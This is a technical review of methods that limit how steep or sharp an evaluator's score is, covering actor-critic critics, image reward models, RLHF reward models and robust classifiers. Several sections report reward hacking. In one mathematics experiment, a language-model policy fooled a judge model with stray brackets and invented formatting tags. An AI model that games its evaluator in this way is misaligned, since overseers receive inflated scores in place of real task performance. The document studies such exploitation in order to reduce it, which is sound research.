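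Limiting the slope could still reduce exploitation in systems that follow the evaluator's gradient. In DQN, each action has its own output, so limiting how fast values change with the screen image hardly limits how much the values of two actions can differ. But an actor that climbs the critic's gradient with respect to the action relies on the slope that a Lipschitz limit restricts.

### Critics that an actor climbs

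Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied such actors in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*. They trained simulated robots from camera images and replaced the usual small networks with deeper ones that had layer normalization and skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. The table shows average returns over ten runs with DDPG.

| Task | Small network | Deeper network | Deeper, with spectral normalization |
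|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker, walking | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole, rare rewards | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper, standing | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher, easy version | 756 | 77 | 802 |

On a pole-balancing task where the deeper network failed, the critic's loss on its stored experience rose dramatically, and the gradients grew and spiked, especially the actor's. Overfitting, the obvious explanation, should have lowered that loss, since a larger network can memorize a small set of experience. Bjorck and colleagues concluded that gradients exploded as they passed through the critic to the actor. With SAC, the deeper normalized network beat the small plain one on all 15 tasks they tried.

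This is still mainly evidence about stability. Bjorck and colleagues normalized both the actor and the critic, and they did not measure whether the critic overrated the actor's actions less or whether its gradient pointed in a better direction. Their method also did not limit the critic's slope to 1. It left the first and last layers unnormalized, and the skip connection in each of the critic's four blocks meant that the block could double the distance between two inputs, even before counting the effect of layer normalization.

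A stricter limit may explain the failure in a later comparison. Lee, Kwak and colleagues added either spectral normalization or a gradient penalty to TD3's critic and reported these average returns:

| Critic | Lunar Lander | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 228 | 4,834 |
| Spectral normalization | −970 | 14 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.01 | 196 | 5,012 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 203 | 4,990 |
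| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 180 | 4,142 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 10 | not reported | 484 |

With spectral normalization, the actor's commands showed no measurable oscillation, probably because they hardly changed. If every layer has norm 1, this is because the critic's scores can't differ by more than the distance between its inputs. Lunar Lander has two engine controls, each ranging from −1 to 1, so no two actions are more than about 2.8 apart. Their scores can therefore differ by at most about 2.8, although a safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. The critic's biases can raise or lower all its scores together, but they can't create a difference that large between nearby inputs.

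Small gradient penalties changed returns little. Plain TD3's returns had a standard deviation of 74 on Lunar Lander and 423 on Walker over five runs, so the differences at λ = 0.01 and 0.1 could be due to chance. Large penalties lowered returns, as one would expect if they flattened correct slopes along with wrong ones. Lee and colleagues got better returns with their own method, PAVE, which scored 264 on Lunar Lander and 5,563 on Walker. PAVE mainly steadies how the action gradient changes from state to state.

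Other limits on critics also help unevenly. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) normalized both actor and critic on two sets of simulated robot tasks, and the benefit depended on the networks' activation function. In *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a regularizer that discourages a critic from spreading its signals over many singular directions improved TD3 on HalfCheetah, but the gain didn't transfer consistently to other tasks.

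### Policy gradients from smoothed scores

Gaussian smoothing is the basis of Na and Lee's alternative to DDPG, which moves the actor toward random shifts that score well:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\;\frac{w}{\sigma}\;Q\big(s,\mu_\theta(s)+\sigma w\big)\right]$$

On average, the critic's gradient at randomly shifted actions equals the gradient of the smoothed critic. The critic's targets also use shifted actions, so the critic learns the value of a policy that acts with noise.

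The method generally beat DDPG with stepped rewards and lost to it with smooth ones, but there were large exceptions both ways, so the smoothness of the reward is evidently not the only thing that matters. With smooth rewards, the method scored 3,742 to DDPG's 1,704 on Ant, and 9,343 to 280 on the inverted double pendulum. With stepped rewards on Humanoid, it scored only 144 to DDPG's 580.

Noise in the estimate may be one of the others. Adding 1,000 to every value of Q has no effect on DDPG's step, but here it adds 1,000w/σ to each sample. That term averages to zero over many shifts, although its standard deviation for a single shift is 10,000 when σ = 0.1. The formula subtracts no baseline to reduce this noise.

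Na and Lee also prove a limit on how far smoothing can distort the true values. With m action components, the distortion is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,L_Q\,\sigma\sqrt{m}}{1-\gamma}$$

where L_Q is a slope limit that depends on the rewards and the robot's dynamics. At γ = 0.99, with L_Q = 1, σ = 0.1 and six motors, this is about 24. The proof assumes that rewards change gradually with the action. Stepped rewards jump, so the guarantee doesn't cover the setting in which the method won most often.

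### Testing for less exploitation

Gogianu and colleagues' optimizer experiment could separate the two explanations, but neither Bjorck and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues repeated it with an actor that follows its critic's gradient. If scaling ε gave a deeper DDPG critic the same gains as spectral normalization, steadier training would be enough to explain them. Another test would be to freeze a trained critic and train an actor to follow its gradient. Because the critic would no longer be training, any improvement in the true return would have to come from the critic's shape. Measuring how much the critic overrates the actor's own actions would also help, although the spectrally normalized critic in the simulated dog tasks showed that low scores alone prove little.

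The result of such a test would depend on how far the actor could move. The distance bound limits false gains only within a fixed distance d, and an actor that moves farther can make the same false gain on a gentler slope. A gentler slope may not slow the actor down either, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. If the critic's slope falls to a tenth of its former value everywhere, the actor's weights move almost as fast as before, as long as the gradients stay well above Adam's ε.

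Research on language models gives some indirect evidence that limiting an evaluator's steepness reduces exploitation. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the training gradient correlates with the reward model's accuracy. The evidence is indirect because that gradient is taken with respect to the language model's weights, not the reward model's input.

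## Preferring outputs where the reward is flat

Two methods from 2026 steer the optimizer away from narrow peaks in the evaluator's score, rather than changing the evaluator to limit its steepness. The reasoning is that a score is probably wrong if it collapses after a tiny change. One method trains image generators and the other language models. Both usually improved on standard training, but neither can detect an error that covers a wide area.

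### Sharpness around one output

The sharpness of a score r at an output x is the most it can fall within a small distance ρ:

$$S(x) = r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} r(x+\epsilon)$$

Suppose a reward model gives one picture 10 points and another 8, but the worst small change to each picture lowers the first score to 2 and the second to 7. An optimizer that maximizes the worst nearby score chooses the second picture. The narrow peak around the first picture remains in the reward model, so an ordinary optimizer can still find it. A Lipschitz limit would have kept the reward model from forming such a narrow peak anywhere.

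Finding the exact worst change takes a search, so in practice the software takes one step down the gradient g = ∇r(x):

$$r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right) \approx r(x) - \rho\,\|g\|$$

For small ρ, then, the optimizer maximizes the score minus ρ times the slope. This penalty changes the direction of the climb only where the slope varies. Where the slope is constant, as with the earlier tilt of −2x, the penalty is the same everywhere, so the climb continues as before.

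### Flattened rewards for image generators

Kim and Sim applied the idea to generators that learn from a reward model's backpropagated gradient. Their method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning, works as follows:

1. The generator makes a picture, and the software computes the gradient of its score with respect to the picture and to the generator's weights.
2. It moves the weights a distance of 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and does the same to the picture.
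3. It computes the gradient again at this worsened point and uses it to update the original weights.

The change to the weights comes from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a supervised learning technique for finding weights where small changes raise the loss only a little. The change to the picture resembles an adversarial attack, but Kim and Sim don't retrain the reward model on the changed pictures.

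The change to the picture, as the formula defines it, is tiny. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 color values, so a change with a total length of 0.01 shifts a typical value by about 0.00001, which is hundreds of times smaller than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The change to the weights can alter the picture more.

Kim and Sim trained four generators on HPSv2, a reward model that learned from people's rankings of pictures. The table shows results for DRTune, one of the training methods they tried. Each cell gives the average score before training, after ordinary training and after flattened training. PickScore and ImageReward are other reward models, which they did not use for training.

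| Generator | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.57 → 34.93 → 35.57 | 20.55 → 21.91 → 21.92 | −0.069 → 0.842 → 0.903 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 28.92 → 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.56 → 22.78 → 22.94 | 0.921 → 1.095 → 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 30.48 → 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.40 → 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.123 → 1.162 → 1.212 |
| Flux.1-dev | 29.76 → 29.99 → 30.25 | 22.51 → 22.59 → 22.67 | 0.906 → 0.926 → 0.961 |

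(For the 0.903 in the first row, one of the paper's tables has 1.452, but its text and another table have 0.903.)

Flattening raised every score, though often only slightly. On Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary training had lowered PickScore, which suggests some overoptimization. Flattening brought the score back to where it started.

Flattening also raised the HPSv2.1 score, which should have fallen while the other two rose if the method worked mainly by keeping the generator from exploiting errors in the reward. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from better optimization. The clearest case is AlignProp, a training method that backpropagates through a random number of denoising steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 only from 23.57 to 24.93, while the flattened version reached 32.02. Clark and colleagues had found that gradients can explode over many steps, so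 flattening may have stabilized the training.

Staying closer to the original generator doesn't fully explain the gains. Kim and Sim measured how far the pictures had moved from the original ones using FID, a standard distance between two sets of images. Flattening cut this distance from 76 to 49 with the training method ReFL but raised it from 89 to 93 with another method, DRTune. They also asked 17 people to compare pictures, but describe the result as supporting evidence because the study was too small to settle the matter.

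### Correlations within one training run

Kim and Sim's case for blaming sharpness rests on two correlations. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked PickScore, ImageReward and the sharpness of the reward during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward.

These measurements come from successive points in a single run. Any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly, even if neither affects the other, so the number of steps completed might have predicted PickScore just as well. Comparing pictures from the same stage of training would be a better test. Kim and Sim also preferred the one-step measure of sharpness because it correlated best, so the reported correlations are somewhat inflated.

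The comparison scores also come from learned evaluators, which make errors too. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes PickScore as a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, fine-tuned on about 500,000 crowd judgments. ImageReward starts from a different model and was trained on about 137,000 expert rankings. HPSv2 also started from CLIP, so it may share errors with PickScore.

HPS and ImageReward share a racial bias. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the generators fixed and used reward gradients to adjust the starting noise. After they did this with either reward model, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures that initially showed Black people as showing White people, although the prompts did not mention race. A generator that drifted this way would score higher on both.

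### Penalizing the policy gradient of a language model

Text can't change by a tiny amount, so Ackermann and colleagues look for flat regions in the language model's weights instead. If J(φ) is the average reward that a model with weights φ earns, they maximize

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

This is gradient regularization of the policy. The software computes the policy gradient g₁, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, and computes a second gradient g₂ from the same sampled answers. It then updates the original weights with

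$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1)$$

where ε sets the size of the trial move. In the mathematics experiments γ and ε were both 0.001, so the update was simply g₂, much like the weight change in Kim and Sim's method. The second gradient adds little time. In one setup it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The penalty acts during optimization, when it is larger on the steep sides of a narrow peak. It does not remove sharp peaks, because the gradient is zero at every exact maximum, whether sharp or flat.

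### From flat weights to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues argue in three steps that flat optima are associated with accurate rewards. They start from the fact that gradient penalties tend to lead training toward flat maxima, where any small change in the weights reduces the reward only slightly.

Next, they assume a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution around a mean. Changing the policy's weights shifts this mean, so if small changes in the weights never lower the reward much, small shifts in the action don't either. If the reward model's slope also changes gradually, two nearby actions from this policy will rarely get very different scores.

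The last step assumes that the true reward has a Lipschitz constant L. Two actions within a distance δ then differ in true reward by at most Lδ, so a reward model that separates them by more than some larger amount K must be wrong about them. The error shows up in the Bradley-Terry loss, the usual training loss for reward models, which is low when the model predicts people's choices well. Compared with the true reward, the reward model's loss is higher by at least

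$$2\,\big(s(K) - s(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

where s is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and P is the share of action pairs that are close together but separated by more than K. With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

This inequality implies that a reward model with steep pairs is wrong, but a model without them can be wrong too. The earlier evaluator 2 − x, for example, has no steep pairs but ranks every pair backwards.

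The assumption of a normal distribution fits a robot much better than a language model, because changing a language model's weights only moves probability from one fixed text to another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that the policy gradient nearly vanishes whenever the language model's likely answers get similar scores, however accurate the reward model is. The reward is therefore perfectly flat around a model that always gives the same fraudulent answer and gets full marks. Similar scores also slow real improvement. Cutting their variance 1,000-fold multiplies the proven minimum training time by 10.

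Assuming that the true reward is smooth requires a meaningful distance between texts. "The answer is 12" and "the answer is 13" are close by most measures, but only one can be right. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in meaning, perhaps using a language model's internal representations. They concede that the true reward for a reasoning problem may be nonzero for only one answer, which would break the assumption. Smoothness is more plausible for pictures, since people can't see a change of 0.00001 in each color value, and such a change shouldn't shift their preferences abruptly.

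*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) pointed out that flatness in the weights also depends on how a network stores its function. A network that computes w₁w₂x gives the same output with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1. Raising w₂ by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1x in the first case and by x in the second. Some measures of sharpness correct for this, but *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even those do not reliably indicate which models do well on new data.

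### Results against a KL penalty

The method often works despite gaps in the theory. Ackermann and colleagues first tested an indirect version, called reference resets, on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold reward. Training uses an ordinary KL penalty, but every 200 steps the current policy becomes the new reference. With resets, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62% to 78% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54% to 70% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It stayed at about 82% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

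No constant penalty weight matched the resets in practice, and neither did a weight that shrank on the same schedule, even though resets are equivalent in theory to a smaller weight. With penalty weight β, the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β), where π₀ is the reference. Repeating this k times, resetting the reference each time, gives π₀ exp(kr/β), the same as one long round with weight β/k.

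Within each round, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's loss fell together, so Ackermann and colleagues credit the flatter regions. This is again a correlation within a training run. In an appendix, they also credit the KL penalty with keeping the policy near the good region from the previous round, an explanation that doesn't depend on flatness.

They then replaced the KL penalty with the explicit gradient penalty. The first three rows below show the percentage of answers to general instructions that beat a reference answer. The other rows show the percentage of school mathematics problems solved.

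| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, exact checking, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, exact checking, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
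| Mathematics, model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The largest gains came with the model judge. The judge was given the correct answer, but the policy learned to fool it with stray brackets and invented formatting tags. Without a penalty, the policy gradient grew as the policy learned this exploit, so in this case the exploit did coincide with steepness. Even with the gradient penalty, the smaller model's solve rate was 15 percentage points lower than with exact checking.

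The comparison favors the new method in some respects. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the KL weight for the instruction tasks but not for mathematics, where they also trained the gradient penalty with a higher learning rate. On the instruction tasks, they used the same language model to label the preferences and judge the results. They also stopped those runs early based on the win rate, so the table doesn't show whether the penalty prevents a later decline. In a side experiment on the Reddit summaries, the explicit penalty reached at most 58% with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, below the 62% that a tuned KL penalty reached in the main comparison. The side experiment used one run per setting and may not be strictly comparable with the main one.

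The best evidence for the theory comes from directly measuring the reward model's loss on the policy's own answers in the same summary task. With a strong gradient penalty, this loss fell below its value at the start of training, which means the policy had moved to answers that the reward model ranked more accurately than the initial ones. KL penalties and reference resets did not bring the loss below its starting value.

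The gains with exact checking need a different explanation, because a correct answer key has no errors for the policy to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues noticed that ordinary training concentrated on easy formatting points and easy questions. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) applied SAM to training with exactly checked answers in six comparisons on mathematics. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points on average, while accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues attribute the rise to flatter training keeping some probability on rare correct solutions, where ordinary training puts nearly all of it on a few solutions. Some of the benefit in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments may also be unrelated to errors in the reward.

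### A broad hill in the wrong place

Ackermann and colleagues state the main limit themselves: their argument doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong, and the penalty could even drive a policy into one. Let the output be a number x between 0 and 10, with a true reward that has one narrow peak:

$$f(x) = \max\big(0,\; 1-4(x-2)^2\big)$$

Let the evaluator score this peak perfectly but add a lower, wider hill around x = 8:

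$$r(x) = f(x) + \max\big(0,\; 0.9-0.1(x-8)^2\big)$$

| Output | True reward | Score | Worst score within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.875 |

An optimizer that maximizes the score correctly chooses x = 2, but one that maximizes the worst score nearby chooses x = 8, which is worthless, so here the preference for flat regions causes the mistake. Monitoring the gradient wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the slope never exceeds 0.6 on the false hill but reaches 4 on the true peak.

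*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) describes the usual intuition for flatness, which assumes that the true landscape is a copy of the training landscape shifted sideways. A wide peak then loses much less from the shift than a narrow one. That assumption fails when the reward model has an extra hill, because shifting the true reward sideways would not create one. In supervised learning too, Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found two-layer networks for which some of the flattest solutions fail on new data.

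Ackermann and colleagues say they know of no reward with flat but wrong maxima. However, image reward models have errors that look broad. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, vivid and detailed pictures, while PickScore gives higher scores to dim, muted and simple ones. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), HPSv2 scores kept rising during training while the pictures became severely oversaturated at around step 160. The newer HPSv3 has a related fault. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), it scored a color picture above a black-and-white one when the prompt specified black and white.

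None of these papers measured sharpness, but brightness and color can change gradually across a whole picture, so an imperceptible change to the pixels would hardly remove a reward model's bias toward certain brightness levels or colors. In Kim and Sim's experiments, flattened training raised the HPSv2.1 score further, so it may also have made the pictures more vivid. PickScore, which favors less vivid colors, rose slightly too, which suggests that saturation does not explain the whole gain.

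## Image evaluators whose gradients people can recognize

Kim and Sim's flattened training shifts a picture in the direction that lowers its score, but leaves the reward model unchanged. Adversarial training makes a similar shift and then retrains the evaluator on the shifted picture. Most research on it uses image classifiers, which give a picture a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as dog or frog. Each class score is an evaluator meant to measure whether people would see that object in the picture. Following the gradient to raise an ordinary classifier's dog score adds something like static to a picture, while doing the same with an adversarially trained classifier adds visible dog features. Adversarial training can therefore change a gradient's direction as well as its steepness.

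### Training on the worst small change

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, write adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where x is a picture, y is its correct class, and the loss is high when the classifier f gives that class a low probability. The inner maximum finds the change δ that hurts the classifier most. The outer minimum adjusts the weights θ so that the classifier still gets the changed picture right. The radius ε limits either the change in each pixel value, often to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an L∞ limit), or the length of the whole change (an L2 limit).

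The software approximates the worst change with projected gradient descent. It changes the picture slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if the total change exceeds ε, and repeats this a few times, whereas Kim and Sim's method takes one step.

A simple linear classifier shows how adversarial training can change the gradient's direction. Suppose the outline of an animal shifts certain pixel values by 0.3 in the direction of the correct class, and a faint texture shifts thousands of others by 0.01. An ordinary classifier uses both, and may rely mostly on the texture because so many pixels carry it. If an attack can change each pixel by 0.031, it reduces the outline's shift to 0.269 but reverses the texture's to −0.021. The texture then points to the wrong class on average, so training drives its weight to zero, leaving only the outline in the gradient. A Lipschitz limit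 could instead shrink both weights in proportion, without changing the gradient's direction.

Ordinary training controls the gradient much less. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class's raw score changes the gradients of those scores, but the function cancels out when softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The gradients of the probabilities therefore stay the same, but adding a ripple that is zero at every training image to one class's score would change them too.

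In adversarial training, the attack uses the model's gradient to alter the pictures, so the training loss depends on that gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) gives this reason for guiding an image generator with an adversarially trained classifier.

### From static to recognizable features

Tsipras and colleagues observed in 2019 that the gradients of robust classifiers looked meaningful to people, and Santurkar and colleagues then used a robust classifier to produce simple pictures (both recounted in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023). Kaur, Cohen and Lipton introduced the name "perceptually aligned gradients" in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), where they asked whether the effect depends on adversarial training.

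Kaur and colleagues tested a classifier made robust by Gaussian smoothing, whose underlying network had also trained on noisy pictures. Starting from a photograph, they changed the image to raise its score for a different class, using 20 noisy copies to estimate each gradient. The result resembled the target class, as it did with an adversarially trained network, whereas an ordinary network produced a grainy version of the original photograph. Stronger noise tended to produce a single coherent object, and weaker noise produced scattered features. When they started from random blurs instead of photographs, the pictures were recognizable but often incoherent. One solar dish, for example, was made of several overlapping dishes.

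These comparisons relied on looking at examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran a harder test with measurements. They took 18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, started from random pixels, and climbed until a class's probability passed 90%. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting pictures spread over:

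$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λ_j is the variance of the pictures along direction j. If the variance is equal in every direction, d is the full number of dimensions, and if all of it lies along one direction, d is 1. Real photographs of a class had a value of about 10. An ordinary classifier's pictures had about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so almost any kind of noise could lead to a confident answer. The most robust classifiers still had about 250.

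Even with robust classifiers, most of the generated pictures looked like noise. The most robust classifier shown, which classified 71% of attacked pictures correctly, produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, but one that classified 43% correctly produced nothing recognizable. A classifier can therefore resist many small attacks on photographs and still have a misleading gradient when gradient ascent starts far from any photograph.

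### Robust versions of CLIP

CLIP is a closer relative of image reward models, since both PickScore and HPSv2 started from it. It converts a picture or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores how well they match by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, hardened its image encoder φ with existing methods. One of these keeps the embedding of an attacked picture close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean one:

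$$\min_\phi\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|^2$$

Text inversion starts from a noisy grey image and changes its pixels to raise its similarity to a text prompt. Ordinary CLIP produced mostly noise, while the robust versions produced clearly recognizable features of the subjects, which included famous paintings and public figures. Photographs reconstructed from the robust versions' embeddings, which are just 640 numbers long, showed the original subject, colors and even some small lettering, although some were mirror images.

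Croce and colleagues also compared the models with people's judgments of which of two pictures is more similar to a third. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of judgments, NIGHTS and BAPPS, before and after an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. None of these models was trained on similarity judgments.

| Version of CLIP | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
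|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| Robust, trained to preserve embeddings | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| Robust, trained on labelled classes | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |

Robust training improved the models' agreement with people even on unattacked pictures, although the same models became less accurate at naming objects. After training on NIGHTS judgments, ordinary CLIP scored 95.4% on that set and the robust versions scored 95.3% and 95.0%. This training removed ordinary CLIP's disadvantage on unattacked NIGHTS pictures, but its accuracy under attack stayed at zero.

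Recognizable pictures can still be unrealistic. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) reports this problem with an earlier adversarially trained CLIP, which also needed its gradient averaged over many altered views of the picture. Their version is also trained to give low scores to pictures made by following its gradient to raise its score. This improved FID from 47.6 to 34.8 (lower is better), even with a smaller network.

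### Why robust training turns the gradient

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Srinivas and colleagues treat this part as a curved surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small change along the surface gives another plausible picture, and a small change away from it looks like noise. A classifier has off-manifold robustness if changes away from the surface account for only a small share ρ of its response to random noise u:

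$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}\le\rho$$

For very small noise with variance σ² in each direction, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately the gradient times u, and the average of its square is σ²‖∇f‖². The same holds for the part of the noise that leaves the surface, so the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

The classifier is insensitive to noise away from the surface exactly when its gradient lies along the surface. For example, if a gradient has a component of 3 along the surface and 4 away from it, the component away from the surface accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the gradient's squared length. If training shrinks that component to 1, its share falls to 10%.

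Robust training penalizes slopes in all directions, but the classifier needs slopes along the surface to tell one class from another. Slopes that lead away from the surface don't help it classify the training pictures, so those shrink first. Srinivas and colleagues do not prove that deep networks behave this way, but their experiments support it. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths. As the strength increased, the classifiers became less sensitive to noise away from the surface, while their sensitivity to noise along it stayed about the same.

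They also compared the classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which estimate how to make a picture more typical of its class. The similarity rose with training strength up to a moderate level, then fell along with accuracy, because very strong training also flattened useful slopes.

The theory explains why climbing the gradient produces plausible changes, but doesn't show that they are the right ones. A brightened photograph is also plausible, so a gradient that lies entirely along the surface could still point toward the bright, vivid pictures that HPSv2 is biased toward. Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier covers only the parts of a picture that carry information about the class. This excludes the background only if the background is unrelated to the class. If every cow in the data stands on grass, adding grass can raise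 even this classifier's cow score.

### Whether aligned gradients produce robustness

Ganz and colleagues tested the link in the other direction. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked pictures, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_t,\;g(x,t)\big)\Big)$$

where g(x, t) is a target direction that should make picture x look more like class t. One simple target pointed from the picture toward the average of all training pictures in class t. A better one came from a diffusion model, as the difference between its gradient for that class and its gradient for pictures in general. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a standard network.

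| Training | No attack | L2 attack, 0.5 | L∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients aligned to class averages | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Gradients aligned to a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Aligning the gradients made the classifiers much more robust, and increasing the weight λ strengthened both the alignment and the robustness. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, alignment to a diffusion model gave 66% accuracy under L2 attack, while adversarial training gave about 46%.

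The class-average result also means that robustness is limited evidence of an accurate gradient. An average of thousands of pictures is a blur, so a classifier can become fairly robust by following a crude direction. Designers therefore have to test an evaluator's gradient directly to know how accurate it is.

### Guiding a generator with a robust classifier

Classifier guidance is a practical test, because it uses the gradient to make pictures. At each step of a diffusion model, guidance adds the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the requested class y, given the partly denoised picture x_t. The reason comes from Bayes' rule:

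$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

A more accurate classifier gradient should produce better pictures. Kawar and colleagues trained a robust classifier on partly noisy pictures, using attacks of length up to 0.5 that stopped as soon as they fooled it. They used the classifier to guide an existing diffusion model that took the class as an input, and generated 50,000 pictures with each method. Precision measures how many generated pictures look like real ones, and recall measures how much of the variety of real pictures they cover.

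| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Most of the improvement in FID came from using any guidance. The robust classifier added a little more realism but reduced variety. FID also depends on a classifier's internal features, so a gradient that exploits classifiers might improve FID without improving the pictures.

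A survey gives better evidence. People compared 200 pairs of pictures, and the two pictures in each pair were made with the same class and starting noise. Leaving out people who didn't choose a side, most preferred the robust classifier's picture in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. Of all 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. The advantage is modest, perhaps because the diffusion model keeps pictures plausible even when the classifier's gradient is poor.

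### Changes that also alter what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, directly tested how robust gradients affect people's judgments. They changed photographs by following the gradients of ordinary and robust networks. They then recruited 119 people, showed them the pictures for a fifth of a second each, and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab.

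The changes had a length of up to 30, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of 30 spread evenly over an image shifts each pixel value by about 8% of its range, so it is often visible. But random changes of this size do not usually alter what people see in the image, and changes made with an ordinary network didn't either.

Image changes made with a robust network altered which category people saw. When the changes were designed only to move the network away from the correct category, people no longer chose that category about 90% of the time. When they were designed to move it toward a particular new category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target category, within the same limit on the size of the change, had no noticeable effect. The results hardly depended on viewing time between 0.1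 and 0.8 seconds. The network had been trained against changes of length 3, so its gradient remained informative at ten times the distance used in training.

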